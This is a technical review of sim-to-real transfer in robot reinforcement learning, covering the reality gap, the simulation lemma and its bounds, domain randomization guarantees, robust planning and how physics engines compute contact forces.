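# Sim-to-real transfer for reinforcement learning: simulator fidelity, rare catastrophes and online adaptation

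## How robots are trained in simulation and why they fail outside it

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's controller in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical machine. Most research on robots that learn to walk uses this approach, and engineers have also used it for robot hands, robot arms and racing drones. The training method is usually reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and changes itself to score higher. A controller that does well in the simulator can still stumble or fall on hardware, because every simulator simplifies the physical world.

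### A four-legged robot learning to walk

ANYmal is a four-legged robot made by ANYbotics, with three motors in each leg. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained the robot to cross slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles at a commanded speed and heading. Their set-up has all the standard parts of a reinforcement learning problem.

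The *state* is everything that determines what happens next, including the position and speed of each body part, the forces under the feet, and the shape and slipperiness of the ground. The robot's computer never has all of this information, so it works from an *observation*. For ANYmal, this consists of the speed and rotation of the body, the direction of gravity, the angle and speed of each joint, the previous actions, and 108 measurements of ground height around the body. The *action* is a set of target angles for the twelve joints. A simple feedback loop at each motor turns the difference between the target and actual angle into a torque. The *policy* is the learned rule, here a neural network, that maps what the robot has observed to its next action. It outputs a new action 50 times a second.

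The *reward* is the score for a single step. Rudin and colleagues added up nine terms, and one of the main ones is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|v^{*}-v\|^2}{0.25}\right)$$

where $v^{*}$ is the commanded horizontal velocity and $v$ the actual one. The term equals 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded and drops to about 0.37 when it is off by half a metre per second. Other terms penalise bouncing, high torques, abrupt changes of command and knocks to the knees and shanks, and one pays for longer steps. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest *expected return*, the average total reward over a run:

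$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and 50 actions a second, a reward two seconds away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. Because the observation doesn't contain the full state, the problem is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

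### From the simulator to the hardware

Training starts with a model of the robot (geometry, masses, joints, motors) on artificial terrain. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 copies at once on a single graphics processor. In each round, every copy followed the same policy for 24 steps, which gave 98,304 samples. The learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, then adjusted the policy network to make actions that had turned out better than expected more likely. A second network, the *critic*, provides the expected value by predicting the return from each situation. Training took 1,500 rounds and under 20 minutes, and covered some 147 million actions, equivalent to 34 days of uninterrupted walking.

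A simulated robot that crossed its patch of terrain started again on a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the required distance went back to an easier one. Steps in the terrain grew from 5 to 20 cm as the difficulty increased.

A simulator also holds quantities that the robot cannot sense, such as exact friction, contact forces or the true shape of the ground under a foot. Engineers call this *privileged information*. One way to use it is to give it only to the critic, which is not needed after training, so the policy can run on the robot unchanged. However, according to *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), if the critic receives far more information than the policy does, the reward alone may not be enough for the policy to learn complex behaviour.

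*Teacher-student distillation* gets round this by training twice. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) used it in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* to train the ANYmal robot to cross rough ground without cameras, because direct reinforcement learning did not produce a walking policy in reasonable time. They first trained a teacher policy with exact knowledge of the terrain and the robot's contact with it, then trained a student to reproduce the teacher's behaviour using only joint and body-motion sensors. The student receives a history of sensor measurements, which can show, for instance, that a foot has caught on a step. If the history lacks information the teacher used, exact imitation may be impossible, according to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), and the student then needs either a more cautious response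 or another sensor.

The training method has changed little since. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher on exact elevation maps and a student on simulated depth-camera images, in about 4.5 hours on one graphics card. They then ran the student on a Unitree Go2, a small commercial quadruped. Much of their effort went into degrading the simulated camera images. They delayed the images by 0.05 seconds and added false patches of very near or very far depth to imitate blind spots and reflections.

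The last step is to copy the finished network to the robot. If it runs there without further training, the transfer is *zero-shot*. Rudin and colleagues did this with ANYmal, which climbed and descended real stairs. The robot took ground heights from a map it built with a laser scanner, and this map was much worse than the simulated one. This made the robot less robust, mostly at high speed, so they capped the commanded speed at 0.6 m/s.

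Training on the robot from the start would take longer than the 34 days above, which leave out every reset, recharge and repair. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) equates a typical training run to months of continuous operation on hardware, with mechanical wear, falls and a person in attendance throughout. Training on hardware is possible on a small scale. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) had a small quadruped called Minitaur learn to walk directly on flat ground, a soft mattress and a doormat with crevices. They name automatic data collection and safety as the key difficulties, and simulation removes both.

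### The reality gap and the performance gap

Two different quantities go under the name of "the gap", and the survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separates them. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. Its two main components concern motion and sensing:

$$G_{\text{dyn}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\left[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

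$$G_{\text{perc}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{real}}\left[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, $O$ gives the probabilities of the sensor readings in state $s$, and $D$ is any measure of how far two distributions differ. In words: take the situations that occur in reality, compare what the simulator predicts with what happens, and average. The *performance gap* belongs to one particular policy and compares its expected return in the two environments:

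$$G_{\text{perf}}=\left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

Many simulator errors have little effect on $G_{\text{perf}}$, because an error affects the return only if it changes what the robot achieves, and a policy with enough margin can tolerate many errors. Aljalbout and colleagues hold that replicating the real world exactly is neither achievable in practice nor necessary. The best-known example is the policy of Lee and colleagues. Their simulator contained only rigid ground, yet the ANYmal robot walked through mud, moss, snow and running water. It also got over steps of up to 13.4 cm while carrying a 10 kg load, 22.7% of its weight, which they had never simulated. Two robots completed four 60-minute missions in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground search competition, without a locomotion failure. Four hours is long enough to show that the policy could cope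 with that course, but it provides little evidence about failures that occur once in several hundred hours.

Legged robots make and break contact many times a second, and Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Sim-to-Real* that even a tiny discrepancy at such a moment can make the real and simulated motions entirely different. A small performance gap between simulation and reality does not prove that a controller is good, because a policy that makes the robot fall at its first step in both has almost no gap.

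### Four sources of the gap

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes into dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design.

*Dynamics* covers how bodies move and what forces act on them. Contact is a large part of this, since fast simulators replace deforming materials with idealised points and springs. A less obvious part is the battery, whose voltage sags under load and varies with temperature and age. The torque a motor can deliver scales with that voltage, but simulators rarely include any of this, so a fast movement that needs full torque doesn't get enough on the real robot. Motors also respond differently as they heat up, according to the review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024).

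In *sensing*, the pattern of the errors is often a bigger problem than their size. Many simulators add independent random noise of fixed strength to each reading, so a policy can get close to the true value by averaging a few readings. Real sensor errors persist from one moment to the next and depend on motion, lighting and surface. If a depth camera misreads a shiny step, it may misread it in every frame, in which case averaging doesn't remove the error and the robot puts its foot down at the wrong height.

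The *actuation* gap is the difference between how simulated and real motors turn commands into torque. Simulated motors typically respond instantly and in proportion to the command, while real ones lag, have dead zones and reach limits. When Tan and colleagues ran their policies on the Minitaur, the robot often sank to its feet or could not lift them, although the same controller worked in simulation. Their motor model assumed that torque keeps rising with current, but in the real motor it levels off.

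*System design* covers the computers, communication links and safety mechanisms around the policy. A simulator usually runs the policy at one fixed rate with instant feedback. On the Minitaur, the control loop varied between roughly 150 and 200 cycles a second, and the policy typically received feedback 15 to 19 milliseconds after sending a command. A policy trained without delay corrects an error that has already changed, overshoots and corrects again, so the robot starts to oscillate.

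How much each source contributes depends on the task. Tan and colleagues found that controllers learned for the Minitaur did not work on the real robot if the simulator lacked either the better motor model or the delay. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) also identifies motor behaviour and communication delay as the main causes in legged robots. For robot hands, errors in simulating contact are particularly damaging.

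### How optimization exploits simulator errors

Training makes a simulator's errors more harmful because it reinforces any behavior that raises the score, including behavior that exploits those errors. If the simulator lets a foot grip where a real foot would slip, gaits that rely on the false grip score higher, so training reinforces them. The formula for $G_{\text{dyn}}$ does not capture this well because it averages over situations that occur in reality, while training can lead the policy into situations where the simulator is least accurate.

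Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, gave part of the effect a mathematical form. Suppose the true physical parameters $\xi$ (masses, friction, delays) are uncertain, and training uses $n$ sampled versions of the simulator. Let $\hat J_n(\theta)$ be the average return over those versions of a policy with network weights $\theta$. For any policy fixed in advance, this average is a fair estimate. For the policy that comes out on top it is not:

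$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\right]-\max_{\theta}\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right]\;\geq\;0$$

They call the left-hand side the *simulation optimization bias*. It arises, for example, when two gaits are each worth 10 points in reality and a simulator independently scores each one point too high or too low, with equal probability. Both score too low only a quarter of the time, so the higher of the two scores averages 10.5. With ten such gaits, the highest score averages almost 11, and all of the excess over 10 is error. Sampling more versions of the simulator shrinks the bias. But this result depends on the assumption that the real world comes from the same distribution as the samples, so it puts no limit on the harm from something that every version lacks, such as mud.

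In the Minitaur experiments, policies that received motor angles as well as body tilt and rotation scored higher in simulation than policies that received only tilt and rotation, but did worse on the robot. Tan and colleagues suspect that the extra inputs gave the network more simulator-specific detail to fit.

Policies can also fail outside simulation when the simulator is a neural network trained on recorded motion instead of hand-written physics. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined such a system for ANYmal. The published recording contains 200 seconds of walking and no falls, and a network's predictions determine what counts as a fall in the learned simulator. Singh trained new simulators on this recording, and all of them produced policies that fell or stood still in a separate physics model. More accurate prediction did not reliably help. 18 retrained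 copies of the published simulator all predicted motion more accurately than the original over one and eight steps, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. Singh built the test physics by hand and used no robot, so the study tested transfer between two simulations and provides only indirect evidence about hardware.

### Remedies and kinds of evidence

Engineers have three main responses. *Domain randomization* trains the policy in many simulators with randomly varied parameters, so that it tolerates a range of conditions. Rudin and colleagues, for example, gave each simulated robot a different friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25 and pushed it every ten seconds. *System identification* fits the simulator's parameters to measurements of the real system. Tan and colleagues took a Minitaur apart to weigh and measure its pieces, and timed its delays by sending a brief pulse to a motor.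 *Adaptation* changes the robot's behaviour while it is running. In *inference-time adaptation*, the network's weights stay fixed but recent observations affect its actions. In *on-robot learning*, new data from the robot is used to update the policy or a model of the robot's dynamics.

Several kinds of evidence are used to judge how well these methods work. A proof shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold. Laboratory measurements show how much a simulator's forces and motions differ from real ones, and hardware experiments show whether a given policy worked on a given robot under the conditions tested. When failures are too rare to appear in these experiments, statistical methods can estimate their frequency under a stated distribution of conditions. Deployment records show how many failures occurred in the places where operators chose to use the robots.

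## What theory guarantees when the simulator is wrong

If engineers know how wrong a simulator's predictions can be at each step, they can bound how much worse a policy can do in reality than in simulation. The basic result is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on efficient exploration. Later theorems cover domain randomization, planning for the worst case and learning on the real system with a simulator's help.

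### The simulation lemma

Suppose the simulator and reality have the same states, actions and rewards, with every reward between 0 and $R$, and differ only in the probabilities of the next state. Assume also that for every state and action, the *total variation distance* between the simulated and real probabilities is at most $e$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any event, so if $e = 0.01$, the simulated and real probabilities of any outcome of the next step differ by at most one percentage point.

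Let $V(s)$ be the expected return of a fixed policy from state $s$ in reality, and $\hat V(s)$ its expected return in the simulator. Each equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state. The immediate rewards cancel when we subtract one from the other:

$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V]\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[V-\hat V\big]$$

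Here $P$ and $\hat P$ are the real and simulated distributions of the next state. $V$ lies between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$, so its averages under $P$ and $\hat P$ differ by at most $eR/(1-\gamma)$. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference between $V$ and $\hat V$ in any state, then $\Delta \le \gamma eR/(1-\gamma)+\gamma\Delta$, and therefore

$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma e R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the return at stake in each error, and the other reflects the number of steps at which errors can occur.

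With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, the highest possible return is 100. If the error $e$ is 0.001, the difference is at most 9.9. If $e$ is 0.01, the limit is 99, which rules out almost nothing.

Part of this weakness comes from the proof. The recursion counts a fresh error at every step, even for runs that have already diverged. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead tracked how much probability the two environments still share, which is at least $(1-e)^t$ after $t$ steps. For identical rewards, this gives

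$$\Delta\le\frac{R}{1-\gamma}-\frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

The limits in the two examples fall to 9.0 and 49.7. No better formula is possible under the same assumptions, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches the limit exactly. The case has the same kind of error as a simulator that leaves out a permanent breakdown. In one environment, the system stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the other, it has a chance $e$ at each step of dropping permanently into a state with no reward.

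The lemma compares one policy in two environments, but engineers also want to know how much worse the policy that is best in simulation performs in reality than the best possible policy. Lobel and Parr show that this shortfall is at most twice the limit, because the simulator's estimate may be too low for the policy that is really best and too high for the one that training selects, each by up to the limit.

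A policy can transfer well even when the lemma's limit is large. The ANYmal policy that Lee and colleagues trained on rigid ground walked through mud and snow, where the simulator's predictions were wrong at almost every step and the lemma guaranteed nothing. The limit describes the worst case, in which errors are as harmful as possible and never cancel, but a walking controller corrects many of its deviations at the next step.

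Some versions of the lemma are less strict about where the simulator must be accurate. The version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the error over the states that the policy visits in the simulator, so a poor model of stairs does not weaken the guarantee for a robot that stays on flat ground. The bound still contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that further gains must come from training simulators differently, since analyzing the gap more tightly would help little.

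### From returns to failure probabilities

The same reasoning applies to failures. If we treat failure as a state that the system never leaves, the probability of failing within $H$ steps is the probability of being in that state at step $H$. Lobel and Parr's result on shared probability then gives

$$|p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{sim}}|\le 1-(1-e)^H\le He$$

Suppose we pair a simulated run with a real one so that they match as closely as their probabilities allow. At each step, they separate with probability at most $e$, and one can fail without the other only if they have separated.

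A run of 1,000 steps lasts 20 seconds at 50 actions a second. To guarantee a difference below one in a million over such a run, $e$ must be at most about one in a billion. A robot working continuously at this rate would encounter a one-in-a-billion event once every 231 days on average, so ordinary testing cannot confirm that a simulator is this accurate. At $e = 0.00001$, the limit is 1%, so the simulator could show no failures while the robot fails in one run out of a hundred. Sampling methods for rare events can estimate the simulated failure rate precisely, but they do not reduce this difference.

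The direction of the simulator's error also matters, and a limit on the error's size doesn't show it. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) studies safety limits on an accumulated cost, such as the cost of collisions. The difference between real and simulated cost is a sum of signed errors, so overestimates can offset underestimates. In that analysis, this difference increases the data needed for a guarantee only if the simulator predicts a lower cost than the policy incurs in reality.

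### Small errors and the problem of contact

Total variation suits systems with substantial randomness, but robot simulators are often nearly deterministic. Suppose a simulator predicts that a foot will land 100 mm ahead and it really lands at 101 mm. The simulated and real distributions each put all their probability on a single point, and the points differ, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. It would be 1 however far apart the two points were. At $e = 1$, the lemma's bound on the difference is 9,900, even though the highest possible return is 100.

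Bounds based on smoothness use the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example it is 1 mm. To get from distances to returns or costs, these bounds need a *Lipschitz* assumption, which limits how fast a quantity can change as the state changes. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove such a bound for accumulated cost:

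$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_W\big]$$

Here $C_\xi(\pi)$ is the policy's cost in a simulator with parameters $\xi$, and $D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real next states, averaged over the situations the policy meets in simulation. The constant $L_C$ limits how much the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two starting states.

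*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that the growth of errors over many steps also depends strongly on how smooth the model is. Suppose each prediction is off by at most 1 mm, and one step multiplies the distance between two nearby states by at most $K$. The total error after $n$ steps is at most $1+K+\dots+K^{n-1}$ millimetres. With $K = 0.9$, this bound never exceeds 10 mm. After 50 steps, it is 50 mm with $K = 1$ and about 1.16 m with $K = 1.1$.

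Contact can make $K$ very large or infinite. If a foot comes down at the edge of a stair, a 1 mm shift may determine whether it lands on the tread or slips past, and moments later the two motions are centimetres apart. Halving the initial difference does not halve the later one, so no fixed $K$ works for rigid contact. A simulator that replaces hard contact with stiff springs has a finite $K$, but it may be so large that the bound is useless after a few time steps.

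Randomness can restore some smoothness. If the landing point is spread evenly over 10 mm, the chance of missing the edge changes by at most ten percentage points when the average landing point moves by 1 mm. The bound by As and colleagues may therefore hold for a robot in contact with the ground, but nobody can calculate $L_C$ without knowing the real system.

A single limit on the simulator's error is also looser than necessary in situations that the simulator predicts far better than others. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) computes a limit for each state and control input, valid with a stated confidence. The method treats each state variable separately and adds up the chances that a limit is wrong. For a system with 12 variables and 99% confidence in each, the guaranteed confidence for all of them is only 88%.

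### Why training overrates the policy it selects

The simulation lemma holds for every policy, including the one that training selects. The *simulation optimization bias*, which makes the selected policy look better than it is, cannot be negative. For any sample of simulators, the top score $\max_{\theta'}\hat J_n(\theta')$ is at least as high as the score $\hat J_n(\theta)$ of any policy chosen beforehand. Averaged over samples, the top score is therefore at least the true expected return $J(\theta)$ of any such policy, including the best one.

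The selected policy's simulated score usually overestimates its true return by more than this bias. On average, the score exceeds the true optimum by the bias, while the policy's true return equals or falls below that optimum. Muratore and colleagues call this shortfall the *optimality gap*. The full overestimate is the bias plus this gap.

They illustrate the problem with a person in a catapult who is on either Mars or Venus and wants to fly as low as possible. Gravity and the catapult's spring differ between the planets, and the person can only choose how far to stretch the spring. If the planets are equally likely and training uses five samples, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all five are Mars. Training then selects the setting that gives a height of zero on Mars and achieves a perfect score, although the same setting launches the person on Venus.

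Muratore and colleagues' training algorithm, SPOTA, estimates an upper limit on the optimality gap and uses it to decide when to stop training. This protects against overfitting the policy to a small sample of masses or friction values.

### When domain randomization provably works

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, model a randomized simulator as a set of $M$ environments, one of which is identical to reality. Each training run uses a randomly drawn environment, and the policy does not receive its identity as input. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return over the set, and study how far this policy falls short of the best policy for the real environment. This shortfall compares two policies in the same environment, unlike the performance gap.

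Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so over $H$ steps the shortfall is at most $H$. The main theorem lowers this to the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$$

where $D$ limits the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other under a suitable policy. The shortfall grows roughly with the square root of $H$, so the loss per step tends to zero in long runs. If every pair of environments also differs clearly in at least one situation, the shortfall grows only with a power of the logarithm of $H$.

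The proof relies on *memory*, meaning that the policy can use its past observations and actions. A policy with memory can try a few movements, identify its environment and then act accordingly. On ice, for example, the first steps reveal the low friction. Without memory, the policy has to use the same compromise on ice and rubber, and its loss per step may never shrink. Suppose some exploring policy falls short of the best possible return by at most $C$ in every environment. The policy with the highest average return over the $M$ environments then has an average shortfall of at most $C$. No shortfall is negative, so this policy's shortfall in any one environment is at most $MC$.

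The theorem explains why randomization can work without real data, but its bound is of little practical use. With ten environments, $D = 10$ and the formula's unstated constant set to 1, the bound drops below the trivial limit $H$ only after about 1.7 million steps, or more than nine hours at 50 actions a second. Chen and colleagues also prove that every policy must fall short by at least the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$ in some set of environments, so growth with the square root of $H$ is unavoidable in general.

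Two of the theorem's assumptions matter most for robots. The real environment must be in the simulator's set, which it isn't if the set contains only rigid ground and the robot meets mud. The policy must also be able to get from any state to any other. This rules out permanent damage, so the theorem gives no guarantee about catastrophes. Chen and colleagues show that without this second assumption, the shortfall can grow in proportion to $H$, because a policy that tests its surroundings may never recover from the test.

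When parameters vary continuously, the set of environments is infinite, and part of the bound is inversely proportional to the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality. If engineers double the range of each of ten independent parameters, this probability falls by a factor of 1,024, and that part of the bound rises by the same factor. The real loss may be much smaller, but the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* also warns that very wide ranges can make a policy overcautious, even on the robot it was designed for. It recommends measuring the important parameters first and randomizing only around the remaining uncertainty.

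*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) analyses a method that chooses the distribution of simulator parameters under which the recorded real transitions are most probable. The paper proves that this distribution narrows to the true parameters as the amount of data grows without limit, provided that the simulator can represent reality exactly and the recordings are informative enough to single out the true values. A recording of a robot standing still, for example, reveals little about how slippery the floor is. The theorem does not give a failure rate for a finite recording.

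Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the best policy. Recent work proves this for the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradient-based training reaches the best controller for a fixed sample of systems if the systems are not too different. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) proves convergence when training draws new systems at every step, and reports better and more consistent controllers than with a fixed sample. Neither result extends to a neural network controlling a robot that makes and breaks contact.

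### The cost of planning for the worst case

A good average can hide an unacceptable result in some environments. Suppose the limit on accumulated collision cost is 10, and a policy incurs 4 in half of the simulators and 16 in the other half. The policy meets the limit on average, but a real robot that resembles the second group of simulators exceeds it by 60%.

A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the average with the minimum over an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$ of possible dynamics:

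$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;J(\pi,P)$$

If the real dynamics belong to the set, the real return is at least as high as this worst-case value. However, planning for the worst case makes the policy cautious. Suppose a fast gait has a return of 10 on dry ground and 0 on ice, while a slow gait has a return of 6 on both. A robust planner chooses the slow gait even if only 1% of the ground is ice, where the fast gait would average 9.9. This caution is wasteful for a delivery robot that can get up after a fall, but average return is the wrong criterion if a fall could injure someone.

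The shape of the uncertainty set matters as well as its size. As *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) explains, computation is easiest for *(s,a)-rectangular* sets. These let the worst case be chosen separately for every state and action, so the planner may prepare for an unrealistic robot that is heavy at one moment and light at the next. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compares two less restrictive kinds of set in a numerical example. At one level of uncertainty, the same policy has a worst-case reward of 35.63 in a set whose transitions share common factors, and 31.51 in a set that treats each state independently.

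*Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that if the uncertainty set is small enough, the number of samples robust planning needs matches the known minimum for ordinary planning, up to logarithmic factors. For larger sets, the proven bound is higher by a factor of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Computing time depends on how the set measures uncertainty. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) proves efficient running times for two common measures and hardness results for others.

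Several methods optimize for something between the average and the worst case. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, train more often in the simulators where the current policy does badly, without restricting training to the worst one. As et al. keep ordinary randomization but add a penalty to the cost wherever the randomized simulators disagree about the next state. They prove that the resulting policy meets the safety limit in the real system if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's true error. But disagreement is only a proxy for that error, because simulators that all leave out the same effect can agree closely and still be wrong.

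### Transferring exploration instead of the final policy

When a policy fails on hardware, the simulator may still help the robot learn there. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang et al., 2024) argues that collecting useful data takes less precision than completing a task. A robot arm may push a puck to the wrong place because the simulated friction was wrong, but any push that moves the puck provides information about the real friction.

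Wagenmaker and colleagues assume that the simulator's total variation error is at most $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ per step. Over $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy that is best in simulation then loses at most $2H^2\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ compared with the best real policy. A common way to improve this policy is to run it on the robot with occasional random actions and learn from the results. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct a case in which this method needs on the order of $2^H$ runs to bring the loss below a fixed fraction of $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$. The case resembles a combination lock, where random changes almost never produce the right sequence.

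Their alternative trains a collection of policies in simulation that together reach as wide a range of situations as possible. On the real system, each run follows one of these policies up to some step and then takes random actions. A regression on the collected data produces a new policy, and the algorithm keeps whichever scores higher in real runs, the new policy or the original simulation-trained one. If $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ is below a certain threshold, the number of real runs needed to reach any desired accuracy grows only polynomially with $H$. The random actions are necessary because policies that cover the simulator's situations well can still miss the ones that matter in reality.

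The constants limit this theorem's practical use. The sufficient number of runs contains the factor $H^{16}$, which is $10^{32}$ for a 100-step task. Even in a problem with two actions and a two-number description of each situation, the theorem requires $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ to be below about $1/(2048H)$. At that accuracy, direct transfer loses at most 0.1% of the maximum return $H$. That loss can still mean failure in a 1,000-step task whose only reward is one point at the end, since 0.1% of $H$ is then the whole reward. The theorem does not cover simulators with large errors.

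The experiments are more encouraging than the constants in the guarantee. When Wagenmaker and colleagues had a Franka robot arm learn to push a puck in the real world, their method solved the task in all six trials and standard transfer in none. But six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 61%, at 95% confidence. The guarantee also covers only the number of real runs, not the damage that random actions could do during them.

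## How physics engines compute contact forces, and how well they match measurements

The bounds in the previous section take the simulator's error as given. When a robot walks or handles objects, much of that error comes from the *physics engine*, the part of the simulator that computes how bodies move and push on one another. Engineers have fast, well-established methods for computing how a robot arm moves through empty air. The exact laws of contact are difficult to solve quickly, so each engine simplifies them differently.

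### One simulation step

An engine advances time in short steps, often one or two milliseconds long. In their survey *Contact Models in Robotics*, Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) describe the stages of a step. They also re-implemented the main methods in a single program for the survey.

The engine first runs *collision detection*, which finds bodies that touch or overlap. For each pair, it computes where they meet, the direction perpendicular to the surfaces (the *normal*) and the size of the gap or overlap. The usual algorithms handle only convex shapes, so a non-convex object such as a mug must be represented as a set of convex pieces.

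In *constraint assembly*, the engine computes the velocity $v_f$ that the robot would have at the end of the step if nothing touched it. It also computes a matrix $J$ that converts joint velocities into velocities at the contact points. The engine then *solves for the contact forces*. The unknown is the impulse $\lambda$ at each contact, meaning the average force multiplied by the length of the step. The impulses change the velocity according to

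$$Mv'=Mv_f+J^{\top}\lambda$$

where $M$ contains the masses and inertias and $v'$ is the velocity at the end of the step. Finally, *integration* moves every body by its new velocity times the step length $\Delta t$.

If a 1 kg block rests on a floor and the simulator uses a 1 ms step, gravity alone would give the block a downward velocity of about 9.8 mm/s by the end of the step. The solver has to find the impulse that cancels this velocity, which corresponds to a force of 9.8 N over the step. With a single contact, the solver can do this with one division. A hand holding a tool may have dozens of contacts, and the solver has to compute their forces together because a force at any contact changes the velocities at the others.

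Bodies can overlap even if the solver makes no error. If an engine reacts only to bodies that already touch at the start of a step, a foot that lands at 1 m/s can be 5 mm inside the floor after a 5 ms step. The engine can then push the foot and floor apart over the following steps. Moving them back exactly would require repeated collision checks, which take a lot of computation.

### The three laws of rigid contact

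The *Signorini condition* covers motion along the normal. Rigid bodies cannot pass into each other, they can push but not pull, and they exert no force on each other once they separate. If $\lambda_N$ is the normal impulse between two touching bodies and $c_N$ is the speed at which they move apart, then

$$\lambda_N\ge 0,\qquad c_N\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_N\,c_N=0$$

*Coulomb's law* limits friction to a fixed multiple $\mu$ of the normal force:

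$$\|\lambda_T\|\le\mu\lambda_N$$

Here $\lambda_T$ is the impulse along the surface. If a fingertip presses with 10 N and $\mu$ is 0.5, friction can resist up to 5 N in any sideways direction. The permitted forces, drawn as arrows from the contact point, fill a cone called the *friction cone*.

The *maximum dissipation principle* determines the direction of friction when surfaces slide. Friction removes energy as fast as Coulomb's law permits, so it acts at full strength and points directly against the sliding velocity $c_T$:

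$$\lambda_T=-\mu\lambda_N\frac{c_T}{\|c_T\|}$$

Under these laws, each contact can separate, stick or slide, so ten contacts have 59,049 possible combinations. The solver cannot determine in advance which combination applies, because that depends on the velocity, which in turn depends on the unknown contact forces. Finding forces and velocities that satisfy all the laws is a *nonlinear complementarity problem* (NCP). It is not convex, so standard optimization methods are not guaranteed to solve it, and it can have infinitely many solutions.

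### What each formulation gives up

Most engines replace the NCP with an easier problem. Le Lidec and colleagues sort these replacements by the laws they preserve.

| Formulation | Laws it preserves | Resulting error | Engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity (LCP) | Signorini | Friction favours certain directions | PhysX, Bullet, ODE, DART |
| Cone complementarity (CCP) | Coulomb, maximum dissipation | Sliding bodies lift off and still feel a force | MuJoCo, Drake |
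| RaiSim's own model | Signorini, Coulomb | Friction does not point exactly against the motion | RaiSim |
| Full nonlinear problem (NCP) | All three | None from the model, but solvers may fail to finish | Dojo |

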